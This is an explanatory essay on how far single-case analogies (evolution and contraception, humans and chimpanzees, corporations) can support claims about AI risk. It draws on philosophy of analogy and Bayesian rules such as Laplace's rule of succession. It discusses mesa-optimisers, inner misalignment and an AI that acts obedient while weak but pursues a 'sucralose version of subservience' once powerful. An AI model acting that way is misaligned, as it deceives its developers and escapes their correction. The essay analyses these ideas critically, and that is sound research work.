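# How much single-case analogies can support in arguments about AI risk

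## Three cases and the conclusions drawn from them

Nobody has yet observed an AI system that far exceeds humans at everything, so people often argue about the risks of such a system by analogy with something they have observed. The observed case is the source case, and advanced AI is the target case. Three source cases recur in these debates: the evolution of human wants, the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and the business corporation.

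Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet many people today use contraception and choose to have few children or none. Those who cite this case conclude that an AI system will not have the goals its developers trained it to have.

Humans also dominate the planet, though their brains are only about three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. People who cite this precedent infer that a modest improvement in an AI system's underlying machinery could produce a huge jump in what it can do.

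Corporations build airliners and run global supply chains, which no individual could do alone, and they pursue goals of their own, above all profit. Some people conclude from this that superhuman agents already exist and already do harm. Others draw the opposite conclusion, that such agents are survivable, because humanity has lived alongside them for a long time.

### Genetic fitness and the goals of a trained system

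Alignment, in AI research, means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers cannot type those goals directly into a modern system because of how they build it. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) describes the procedure for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Engineers set up a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers, and an algorithm refines those numbers over several months as it works through trillions of words. The finished numbers, called parameters or weights, determine how the model behaves, but nobody can tell by reading them what it will do in a new situation.

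The usual training algorithm is gradient descent. It uses a loss function, a formula that turns the network's errors on a batch of examples into a single number, which is lower when the network performs better. The algorithm calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce that number, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that would, and repeats with a new batch. Each step replaces the parameters $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to every parameter, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Only the measured error guides this procedure, which does not separately check what goals, if any, the network has acquired.

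Natural selection also works by accumulating small changes, though without a formula. The Next Big Idea Club's *The 3.5-Billion Year R&D Lab We Can All Access but Barely Use* lists its ingredients as heritable traits, variation in those traits, and differences in reproductive success. When a population has all three, traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common. Biologists measure that success as inclusive genetic fitness, which is how much an organism's traits spread its genes, counting effects on relatives. A full sister's offspring carries, on average, half as many of an animal's genes as the animal's own offspring does. So an animal that forgoes one offspring spreads more of its genes if doing so lets its sister raise three more.

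*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) compares natural selection with the training of machine-learning systems. Both search through many possibilities (organisms or parameter settings) for those that score well. Most organisms are not trying to achieve anything; a plant just carries out routines that worked for its ancestors. But a human brain makes plans and picks the ones that serve its own objectives, which may differ from what selection favoured. The paper calls such a product a mesa-optimiser, meaning an optimiser produced by another optimiser.

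A toy example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how a mismatch could arise. Developers train an AI system to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. Going to the door and going to red things therefore earn the same reward throughout training. The developers then put the system in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, where the two goals lead to different places. Such a change between the situations a system trained on and those it later meets is called a distribution shift. Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" for the match between the training score and what the programmers meant by it. They use "inner alignment" for the match between the system's own goal and that score, which is the kind of alignment the contraception precedent is about.

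In the precedent, modern technology corresponds to the blue door. For most of human history sex led to children and sweet food supplied scarce calories, so a desire for sex and sweetness did about as well as a desire for descendants would have done. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, adds that apes could not reason about genetic fitness, and that once their human descendants could, they did not switch to pursuing it: "Instead, they invent condoms." On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that tastes that once led people to eat healthily later led them to invent Oreos and Doritos.

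Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, apply this to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A system that acts obediently while it is weak might, once powerful, invent "its own sucralose version of subservience". The review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* highlights this phrase. Sucralose satisfies the taste for sweetness but has almost no calories, so it doesn't meet the need that the taste once served.

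### Brains, chimpanzees and takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Whether it would last decades or weeks matters because a slow takeoff leaves time to notice and correct mistakes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats takeoff speed as a question about the returns an AI system gets from using its abilities to improve itself. If each improvement makes only a smaller one possible, progress fizzles out. If the returns stay roughly steady, growth looks like that of the world economy, perhaps faster. If each improvement makes a considerably larger one possible, the result is a "hard takeoff", in which a single system may quickly leave everyone else behind.

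Human evolution is part of Yudkowsky's case for the last of these. The argument has one version about time and another about anatomy, and people often conflate them. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the version about time, in which humans became far more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, much faster than anything before them had, so AI may at some point speed up in the same way. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes the anatomical version but doubts it. In that version, small differences between brains seem to go with very large differences in performance, so even a short step past human level would greatly improve AI's performance.

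Yudkowsky says that the ratio of brain sizes "tells us very little", because most of the difference probably lies in the brains' algorithms. But he argues that the ratio does rule out the view that large gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware.

Soares combines the chimpanzee precedent with the one about contraception. After humans appeared, the records for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity among animals rose sharply, and humans landed on the Moon without generations of selection among rocket engineers. Soares expects something similar from AI, a "sharp left turn" in which a system's abilities suddenly generalise to fields far outside its training but its alignment does not. Developers who had found the system easy to direct in earlier tests would have learned little about how it behaves afterwards.

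### Corporations, read two ways

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang's 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* starts from Elon Musk's scenario of an AI system that is given the task of picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang writes that the imagined system lacks insight, the capacity to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He argues that machines without insight already surround us, and "we just call them corporations". The novelist Charlie Stross made a similar comparison in a talk that December, reported by Boing Boing (2017). He described corporations as "slow AIs" that optimise for one kind of growth above any moral consideration.

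Chiang takes a fear about AI and redirects it at companies. His stated worry is the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and he does not use corporations to predict that AI will be dangerous. A reader can reverse the comparison and treat corporate misconduct as a forecast of what AI will do, but that is a further argument, with corporations as the source case and AI as the target.

AI Impacts reaches the reassuring conclusion by taking the standard argument for AI catastrophe and replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations tend to be goal-directed, nobody knows a reliable way to give them goals that fully match human ones, and they can do far more than any individual. The argument therefore implies that corporations will take control of the future away from humans. Hardly anyone expects that, so the argument either proves too much or needs a further premise that distinguishes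 AI from corporations. For instance, the humans who make up corporations can restrain them to some extent, and corporations may not be clever or coherent enough to take over.

### Four uses of a precedent

Writers use the sentence "Natural selection shaped humans for genetic fitness, and humans use contraception" for four different purposes, and the same writer sometimes switches between them within a paragraph.

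A single-case analogy can simply illustrate an idea. The example of contraception helps newcomers more quickly grasp the difference between what a process selects for and what its products want. An illustration is not evidence, and an invented story would work as well. Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate growth that feeds on itself. On average, each neutron in the pile produced 1.0006 new ones, enough to double the reaction every two minutes. In a footnote, he adds that "no argument by analogy is intended", since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

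The sentence about contraception can also serve as an existence proof, a single actual case that shows something can happen but not how often. It refutes the universal claim that a process which selects hard for some score must produce minds that pursue that score. Yudkowsky uses it this way in a list of dangers that MIRI publishes, against proposals that assume an AI system will adopt whatever simple goal its loss function expresses. Hubinger and colleagues are more careful. They call evolution an "evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Their caution is reasonable, because human beings prove that such a mismatch can arise in an animal, and it takes another step to conclude that it can arise in a neural network.

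A bolder use treats the mismatch in humans as evidence that a mismatch in AI is more likely than one would otherwise have thought. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky calls human evolution "our one data point" and recommends scepticism towards anyone who ignores "this one warning". This use depends heavily on the similarity between selection and training, which critics dispute. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, for example, attributes the human leap in ability to "evolution-specific reasons".

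Finally, the sentence can suggest a mechanism to look for. One explanation in the MIRI list for why humans did not end up wanting genetic fitness is that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing corrects a goal that happens to match the score in every situation so far. Soares's remark about apes suggests a different explanation, that creatures acquire their drives before they can understand what selection favours. Either idea raises a question that researchers can study in neural networks, such as whether a network settles on simple substitutes for its training objective before it can represent the objective itself. Their findings would not depend on evolution. The terminology has already moved away from evolution in a similar way. Mesa-optimisers were earlier called "optimization daemons", a term that came out of discussions about humans and evolution,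 and Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace it partly because of its human associations.

These uses are open to different objections. Pointing out that gradient descent differs from natural selection doesn't weaken an illustration, but it may greatly weaken an estimate of probability. Writers seldom say which use they intend. One sentence in the MIRI list, for example, combines a claim about probability, that the mismatch happened "in the only case we know about", with a claim about mechanism, that "deep theoretical reasons" favour it.

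The other precedents can also serve as either existence proofs or evidence about probability. Yudkowsky uses the chimpanzee case as an existence proof when he argues from it that exponentially more hardware isn't needed, but anyone who infers from it that a fast takeoff is likely is using it as evidence about probability. AI Impacts uses corporations as an existence proof, in this case a counterexample to a general claim, because they are goal-directed agents with more than human ability and humanity is still in charge. To be reassured about AI by that example is to treat it as evidence about probability.

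### Why writers call the cases single

Soares calls the emergence of humans "the one real example of intelligence being developed", and Yudkowsky laments the "unfortunately narrow data", since the most impressive gains in cognition all come from one species. They are counting the times an outer optimisation process has produced a general intelligence able to build a technological civilisation. Natural selection has shaped millions of species but has done this only once. The billions of people alive today, however many use contraception, belong to that one case. They all inherited their brains from the same evolutionary history, so they are not independent trials of what selection produces.

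Corporations are less obviously a single case, because there are millions of them and they differ in size, purpose and conduct. But they all consist of people, and human laws bind them. If those features explain why humanity has survived corporations, the same explanation covers every corporation, and we would learn very little about an agent without human parts by looking at another thousand companies.

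The contraception and chimpanzee precedents are also not independent, because both describe the appearance of humans, the first in terms of what they want and the second in terms of what they can do. When Soares uses both to argue for the sharp left turn, his predictions about alignment and ability rest on the same event.

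## What makes an argument from analogy strong or weak

Arguments from analogy have a standard form. A source case S resembles a target case T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. True premises don't guarantee the conclusion, so the strength of the argument depends on how much they support it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), written by the philosopher Paul Bartha, returns several times to an argument that Thomas Reid published in 1785. Reid pointed out that the other planets orbit the Sun and get their light from it, as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis, and that several of them have moons. Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they have living inhabitants too. The philosopher Mary Hesse, who wrote an influential book on analogy in 1966, set out arguments of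 this kind in two columns, one for each case. With Mars as the target, Reid's looks like this:

| | Earth (source case) | Mars (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the Sun | orbits the Sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | turns on an axis | turns on an axis |
| | is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

In Hesse's terms, the relations across a row are horizontal and consist of similarities and differences between the two cases. The relations down a column are vertical and connect features within a single case, usually as cause and effect. Reid's horizontal relations all hold, but his argument is weak because nothing in the left-hand column explains why a planet that turns on an axis, or has a moon, should be more likely to support life.

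The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces Hesse's simplest example, a comparison of the Earth with the Moon. The positive analogy includes their spherical shape, and the negative analogy includes the atmosphere, which only the Earth has. The question is whether the Moon, like the Earth, has humans. Humans need air, so the Moon almost certainly has none, however many other features the two bodies share.

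### Counting similarities and matching structures

John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance makes the conclusion somewhat more probable, unless we know it to be irrelevant. He suggested that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they agree in some further property is 0.9. He meant this for things we know a good deal about, such as a new species of plant, and he dismissed Reid's argument because people knew so little about the planets.

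It is hard to judge an analogy by its ratio of similarities to differences because there is no fixed way to count properties. "Orbits the Sun and gets light from it" could be one similarity or two, and the ratio changes accordingly. The known properties are also not a random sample, since people defending an analogy will list similarities and people attacking it will list differences.

A complete and unbiased list wouldn't solve the problem either. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell imagine someone who has examined a single red robin and found that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak has a scratch. It is reasonable to expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not to expect a scratch. Both inferences compare the same two birds, so no measure of the birds' overall similarity can explain why only one inference is good. Davies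 (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, makes the same point about two children who look very alike. The resemblance may help us guess the second child's shirt size from the first's, but not the second child's name.

Some similarities add no support to an argument from analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein compared swans with line segments. The relation "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, runs in both directions, and holds between A and C if it holds between A and B and between B and C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to become even slightly more confident on that basis that line segments of the same length do too.

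Achinstein's analogy is abstract, so it also counts against the idea that structural similarities are the ones that matter. That idea comes mainly from psychology. According to Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), people who interpret an analogy prefer to carry over a whole system of connected relations. When they hear that an atom is like the solar system, they focus on how the Sun's attraction and greater mass cause a planet to revolve around it. They ignore the Sun's higher temperature because it plays no part in that system.

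How closely two cases match fails as a standard for judging arguments from analogy, though it may well describe how people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the search for life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Mars today is freezing, like the lakes, but about 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer, so present-day Mars matches Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars does. But cold makes life harder, so the Antarctic microbes give more support for life on ancient Mars. The shared cold weakens the argument for life on Mars today, and we can only see this because we know something about how temperature affects living things.

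### Hesse's conditions

Hesse responded by imposing requirements on the vertical relations. Her causal condition requires that the shared features be causally connected in the source case to the feature we want to infer, and that there be no compelling reason to deny the same kind of connection in the target. Her no-essential-difference condition rules out an analogy if the target lacks a property or causal relation that is essential to the source case. For example, physicists once developed the theory of heat by treating heat as a fluid, but then discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, because it can turn into mechanical work. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so the analogy was no longer acceptable by Hesse's standard.

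The causal condition rightly counts against Reid's argument, but it also counts against some good ones. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path, noise and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, so Franklin predicted that it would also attract lightning, adding "Let the experiment be made." Nobody knew of a causal link between those twelve features and attraction by points. Franklin had only a strong correlation, but that was enough to make the experiment worth doing. The causal condition also rules out every analogy in mathematics, because mathematics has no causal relations.

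The other condition is weak because whether a difference is "essential" depends on what one is trying to infer. A box has three dimensions and a rectangle has two, which looks like an essential difference, yet mathematicians learn a lot about boxes from rectangles.

### Bartha's two conditions

Bartha builds this dependence on the conclusion into his test. The first condition, prior association, requires a clear connection within the source case between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. The connection can be a causal link, a proof, an explanation or a statistical correlation, so Franklin's argument qualifies. The second condition, potential for generalisation, requires that there be no compelling reason to think the connection could not extend to the target. A known difference defeats the argument if it removes something the connection depends on (a critical disanalogy),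 but not otherwise.

*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) applies the test to rectangles and boxes. Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are $x$ and $y$, the fixed perimeter means that $x + y = c$ for some constant $c$, so the area is $x(c - x)$. Its slope is $c - 2x$, which is zero when $x = c/2$. Then $y = c/2$ as well, and the rectangle is a square.

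This proof is the prior association. It relies on the formulas for perimeter and area, the fixed perimeter, and the calculus rule for finding a maximum where the slope is zero. The next step is to look for counterparts of these for boxes. If the total length of a box's edges is fixed, then $x + y + z = c$, the volume is $xy(c - x - y)$, and calculus has a corresponding rule for functions of two variables. Since everything the proof relies on has a counterpart, it is plausible that the cube has the largest volume, and in fact it does. The number of dimensions is not a critical disanalogy, because the proof doesn't depend on there being only two.

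Suppose the connection in the source case depends on critical factors $X_1, \ldots, X_n$. The analogy passes if we know that at least one of these factors has a counterpart in the target, and we don't know of any that lacks one.

An analogy can make a hypothesis a live option with very little support. Easwaran's review of Bartha's 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning* notes that a single shared feature is enough if nobody knows of a critical difference. This worried Easwaran for much of the book, until an argument about buying a used car mostly allayed the worry. Suppose a buyer is still considering a car she knows is a red 2006 Toyota Prius. Another car on the lot is a red Toyota, and she knows nothing else about it. She can't rule out the second car yet, since for all she knows it is just like the first. In the same way, if a hypothesis is a live option for one case, and a second case might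 be the same in every respect that matters, the hypothesis is a live option for the second case too.

The argument works, but its result is modest, since the buyer hasn't learned that the second car is any good. The less she knows about a car, the harder it is for her to rule it out, so ignorance about the target makes Bartha's test easier to pass. An analogy with something nobody has yet built or examined will therefore rarely fail the test outright.

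The later history of Reid's argument shows how the strength of an analogy can change as people learn more. Life on Earth depends on liquid water and an atmosphere. Easwaran recounts that the analogy became much weaker when astronomers found that Mars lacked both, then recovered when they found that Mars had had them several billion years ago. The discovery of organisms in Antarctic ice and rock suggested that low temperatures were not a critical disanalogy. Then some researchers conjectured that life on Earth began in tide pools. The moons of Mars are too small to have raised tides, so if the conjecture is right, one of Reid's similarities was really a difference, because the moon's size matters. The two-column table suggested what to look for, though it didn't settle whether there was life on Mars.

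### Determination rules

Davies and Russell, who were working on how a computer could reason by analogy, wanted a stricter standard, under which background knowledge would make the conclusion follow with certainty. Some background knowledge does this but makes the analogy pointless. For example, if every 1982 Mustang of this type in good condition is worth $3,500, then Bob's Mustang is worth $3,500, and there is no need to know about John's. So they added a second requirement, that the background knowledge must not yield the answer without the source case.

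A determination rule meets both requirements. It specifies which features settle a question without specifying the answer. A car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value, so if Bob's car matches John's in all of these and John's is worth $3,500, then Bob's is too. They don't determine its colour, which is why nobody can infer that Bob's car is red because John's is. If $F$ stands for the determining features and $G$ for the feature in question, the rule is

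$$\forall x, y \;\; F(x) = F(y) \Rightarrow G(x) = G(y).$$

In the simplest version, either everything with property $P$ has property $Q$ or nothing with $P$ does. In Davies's example, either all cars leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge pay a toll or none do. Anyone who knows this can see whether one car pays and infer whether all the others do.

Determination rules also explain why the more similar case can be the wrong one to use. Davies and Russell describe a program that must infer Jack's native language. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is Italian, male and six feet tall, while Jill is British, female and two inches shorter. Giuseppe resembles Jack in more ways, but the program has a rule that nationality determines native language (with an exception for the Swiss), so it uses Jill's case and correctly outputs English.

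With a true determination rule, an analogy is as good as a deduction. The main objection is that people mostly use analogies when they have no such rule. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine and noticed that one, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed it. Nobody had a list of the properties that determine what a drug does, and such testing is partly meant to catch effects that no theory predicted. Establishing a determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the analogy it would support, and Davies and Russell acknowledge that how to acquire the rules was still an open problem. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) proposes a statistical counterpart, "uniformity",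 for looser connections, but the uniformity still needs evidence.

The precedents for advanced AI are in the same position as meperidine before it was tested. Nobody has established a determination rule for the contraception analogy. Such a rule would list the features of a selection or training process that determine whether its products pursue what the process rewards.

### Norton's local facts

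In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton argues that the search for general conditions is a mistake. He argues that philosophers keep adding clauses to their rules for analogy because every version admits bad arguments or needs intuition to fill a gap, and that no version will be final. For example, Hesse's causal condition requires a theory of causation, but Hesse listed several rival theories without choosing one. An analogy can also fail even when it rests on a causal connection. Sound and water waves depend on a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must have one too, the ether, an idea physicists later abandoned.

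That last example is less damaging than it looks, because a good inductive argument can have a false conclusion, and Bartha says the criteria are fallible. But Norton is right that nobody has produced a complete rule. The more recent *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* also finds no satisfactory unified formal account.

Norton proposes instead that each analogy depends on some particular fact that covers both cases, which Norton calls the "fact of analogy". The clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon in 1610. Galileo watched through a telescope as the edge of the sunlight advanced across the Moon's surface. Bright points appeared in the dark region ahead of the edge, grew, and joined it. On Earth, the rising Sun lights mountain peaks while the plains below are still dark, and Galileo concluded that the bright points were peaks.

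This looks like a textbook analogy between the Earth and the Moon. According to Norton, though, the work is done by the fact that in both places straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows. Given that fact, the rest is geometry. A ray that grazes the Moon at the edge of the light and travels a further distance $d$ before striking a peak shows that the peak has height

$$h = \sqrt{R^2 + d^2} - R,$$

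where $R$ is the Moon's radius. Galileo arrived at about four miles for the highest mountains, which compares well with modern figures. The Earth was only a convenient illustration. Galileo could equally have described a person turning their head in a room lit by a lantern, where the light strikes the tip of the nose before the rest of it.

On this view, anyone who doubts an analogy should investigate the shared fact rather than weigh similarities against differences. Norton shows physicists doing this with the liquid drop model, which treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, but the drop breaks up if disturbed strongly enough. The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed similarities and differences between drops and nuclei, and suspected that the analogy was superficial. They then calculated what the model implied and compared it with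 measurements, without trying to balance the two lists. The model predicted the energy levels of nuclei poorly but gave a good account of when nuclei split. So the analogy was weak for one conclusion and strong for another, although the similarities and differences were the same.

Bartha accepts that Norton's account fits Galileo, and that people eventually find a fact uniting the two cases behind nearly every successful analogy. He objects that this fact is often still in doubt when the analogy is proposed. Galileo already had good independent reasons to believe that light casts shadows on the Moon as it does on Earth. But some nineteenth-century physicists noticed that glowing hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, much as a tuning fork produces only certain notes, and they searched for the whole-number ratios between frequencies that vibrating objects produce. Their only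 evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks was the analogy itself. The idea was reasonable to test, though it turned out to be wrong and quantum theory eventually gave a quite different explanation. Norton's account offers little guidance about whether to take such an idea seriously before anyone has tested it.

The precedents for AI are much closer to the tuning fork than to the lunar mountains. People disagree about whether natural selection and the training of a neural network are instances of one regularity, so nobody can assume it at the outset. Norton's advice to find out is sound, but until someone does, Bartha's test is more useful.

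### Worth investigating or more probable

Bartha's test is meant to show only that a hypothesis is plausible in the sense that it merits investigation. People also use "plausible" to mean fairly probable, which is a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from the first sense, in which a hypothesis either passes an initial screening or doesn't.

In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noted that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow sphere of uniform density. He reasoned that electrical force might therefore weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does. The analogy picked out one law from the many that were compatible with what people then knew, and made it worth testing. It would be artificial to ask whether the analogy raised the law's probability to 0.3 or to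 0.6, whereas Mill's count of nine shared properties out of ten was supposed to produce a number.

Someone who cites contraception to suggest a mechanism that researchers might look for in neural networks needs to show only that the hypothesis is worth investigating, while someone who cites it to argue that misaligned AI is likely needs to show that the hypothesis is probable. Readers can easily mistake a successful argument of the first kind for one of the second, particularly when the hypothesis is alarming and "we should take this seriously" sounds like an estimate of the odds.

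Several philosophers have tried to prove that analogies raise probabilities. Keynes did so by assuming that the universe contains only a limited amount of independent variety, so that features tend to come in groups. But Hesse pointed out that if the two cases have any non-trivial known differences, the analogy leaves the probability unchanged in Keynes's system. His proof is therefore useless for comparing AI with humans or corporations, which differ from it in obvious ways. In *Analogy and Confirmation Theory*, Hesse tried instead to fit analogy into the formal logic of induction that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was developing. Such attempts face the same difficulty that Achinstein's swans raise, which is that a rule based only on an argument's form will also give some support to worthless analogies.

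### Analogies and prior probabilities

Bayesians, who represent a person's confidence as a probability and have a rule for revising it, run into a different problem. Let $H$ be a hypothesis and $E$ a new piece of evidence, and let every probability take for granted whatever the person already knows. Before learning $E$, the person gives $H$ the prior probability $P(H)$. Afterwards the probability should be

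$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H) \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}.$$

The evidence confirms $H$ if this is higher than the prior.

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that an advanced AI system will pursue something other than its training objective, and let $E$ be the fact that humans, who were shaped by natural selection, use contraception. Everyone in the debate knew $E$ before hearing the analogy, so $P(E \mid H)$ and $P(E)$ are both already 1, and Bayes' theorem leaves the prior unchanged. The analogy may have drawn attention to a connection, but it hasn't supplied new evidence.

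Another obstacle is that an analogy is a pattern of similarities and differences, which may not fit into a single proposition $E$. If the hypothesis is new, the person may also not have assigned it a prior. And a special rule that let people raise their confidence without new evidence would face an objection from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who showed that anyone following such a rule would accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

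One reply is that analogies matter earlier, when people choose a prior. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that an analogy can show that a new hypothesis is serious enough to deserve a prior from which later observations could make it the leading hypothesis. Easwaran also sees this as the natural role for analogies, because they consist mostly of old evidence. Easwaran suggests that a person might do better to hold a range of priors than a single one. If the analogy leads them to include some fairly high values in the range, the hypothesis is worth pursuing. Other Bayesians allow people to revise a prior later, when an argument leads them to see old facts differently, but have no rule for how large the revision should be.

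An analogy can properly affect what someone believes about AI, but they shouldn't count it twice. Someone whose prior for misalignment is high because of human evolution cannot then cite human evolution as evidence for raising it further. This restriction doesn't apply to new observations of a laboratory stand-in for the target, since those weren't part of anyone's background knowledge.

### Two questions for any precedent

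The two most useful questions to ask about a precedent are what connects the shared features to the inferred feature in the source case, and whether anyone knows that this connection is missing in the target case.

Human use of contraception has more than one possible explanation. If humans don't pursue genetic fitness because their drives came before any understanding of it, the order in which a neural network learns things is crucial, and a network that understood its training objective early on would be a critical disanalogy. If the reason is instead that nothing corrected goals that happened to coincide with fitness, the order may hardly matter, and the question is whether the network's training situations are varied enough to expose such goals. Gradient descent follows a formula and natural selection doesn't. This is a real difference under either explanation, but it defeats the analogy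 only if the outcome in humans depended on the lack of a formula.

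## How far one observed case can move a probability

A precedent can make a hypothesis worth investigating while barely changing its probability. How much the probability changes depends mostly on what a person assumed before considering the precedent.

### Refuting "never" and estimating "usually"

Human evolution shows that selection can produce minds whose goals differ from what was selected for. But this one case is compatible with that happening one time in a thousand or 999 times in a thousand.

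*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) considers the opposite case, a single failure among many successes. Suppose someone initially considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, then sees $n$ trials, all but one of which succeed. The failure reduces the probability that every trial succeeds to zero, but the probability that the next trial succeeds is still $n/(n+2)$. For 100 trials that is about 98%, compared with about 99% if all 100 had succeeded.

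### The rule of succession

Those percentages come from a formula that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. Under this formula, as stated in *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989), an event that has occurred $m$ times in a row has a probability of $(m+1)/(m+2)$ of occurring the next time. After one success in one trial, the probability is 2/3.

An urn with two balls, each black or white, shows where this number comes from. The urn is equally likely to contain no black balls, one or two. Someone draws a black ball, which rules out the first possibility. An urn with two black balls was twice as likely to produce this result as an urn with one, so the probability that both balls were black is now 2/3. This is also the probability that the remaining ball is black, up from 1/2 before the draw. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier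 proved in 1799 that the answer is the same however many balls the urn holds.

Laplace's own version amounts to an urn with infinitely many balls. The unknown success rate $p$ is the proportion of black ones, and a uniform prior treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of a second success, given a first, is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^2\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

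The rule gives a high probability that the next trial will match the earlier ones, but a very low probability that all trials will. In an urn of $N$ balls, the probability that every ball is black after $m$ black draws is $(m+1)/(N+1)$. With 100 balls and one draw, that is about 2%. *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013) applies the same reasoning to someone who sees photographs of 1,000 priests, all men, out of 400,000 in the world. Starting from a uniform prior, the viewer should assign a probability of only 0.0025 to all priests being male. This sounds absurd, but it follows from the uniform prior, which treats "all of them" as just one of 400,001 equally likely totals.

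Laplace used the rule of succession to calculate that, after 5,000 years of sunrises, the odds in favor of another were 1,826,214 to one. Critics ridiculed him, but Zabell points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates days and seasons. The rule measures only how much support repetition gives for someone who knows nothing else relevant.

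Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's work on the subject after Bayes died, did not count the first observation. He imagined someone newly arrived in the world who sees the Sun and then loses sight of it at nightfall. For Price, this first appearance shows only that the Sun can appear. When it comes back once, he gives odds of 3 to 1 that its chance of returning is better than even. If we treat human evolution the same way, it shows only that what selection favors can differ from what the evolved creature wants. The probability of such a mismatch in the next case is then 1/2, rather than the 2/3 we would get by counting human evolution as the first observation.

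Price's method understates how much the first case should move someone who seriously doubted that the event was possible. Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to the event never happening and spreads the other 50% evenly over all possible rates. Their probability of success on the first trial is 25%. One success rules out "never" and raises their probability for the next trial to 67%. An existence proof can therefore move a probability a long way, but mainly for people who had thought there was a high chance that the event was impossible.

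### Why the same prior can move by different amounts

The general result for one success needs only two facts about the prior. Let $\mu$ be its average, which is also the person's probability for the first trial, and let $\sigma^2$ be its variance, which measures how widely their guesses about the rate are spread. After one success, the probability of another is

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

For the uniform prior, $\mu$ is 1/2 and $\sigma^2$ is 1/12, which gives 2/3 again. If someone is certain of the rate, their prior has zero variance, and one case doesn't change their estimate. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should still assign a probability of 1/2 to heads on the next flip after seeing one head.

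Statisticians often use priors called beta distributions. A person with a Beta($a$, $b$) prior reasons as if they had already seen $a$ successes and $b$ failures, so their probability that the next trial succeeds is $a/(a+b)$. Each new success adds one to $a$. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). With a Beta(1, 9) prior, the probability starts at 10%, and one success raises it to 2/11, or about 18%.

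But Beta(10, 90) also has an average of 10%, and one success raises it only to 10.9%. With Beta(0.1, 0.9), one success raises the average from 10% to 55%. All three people would have given the outcome the same probability beforehand. The last of them thinks the rate is probably close to 0 or close to 1, so a single trial is strong evidence about which. How much a precedent should move someone therefore depends on how much the outcome might vary within the class, as well as how likely it seemed.

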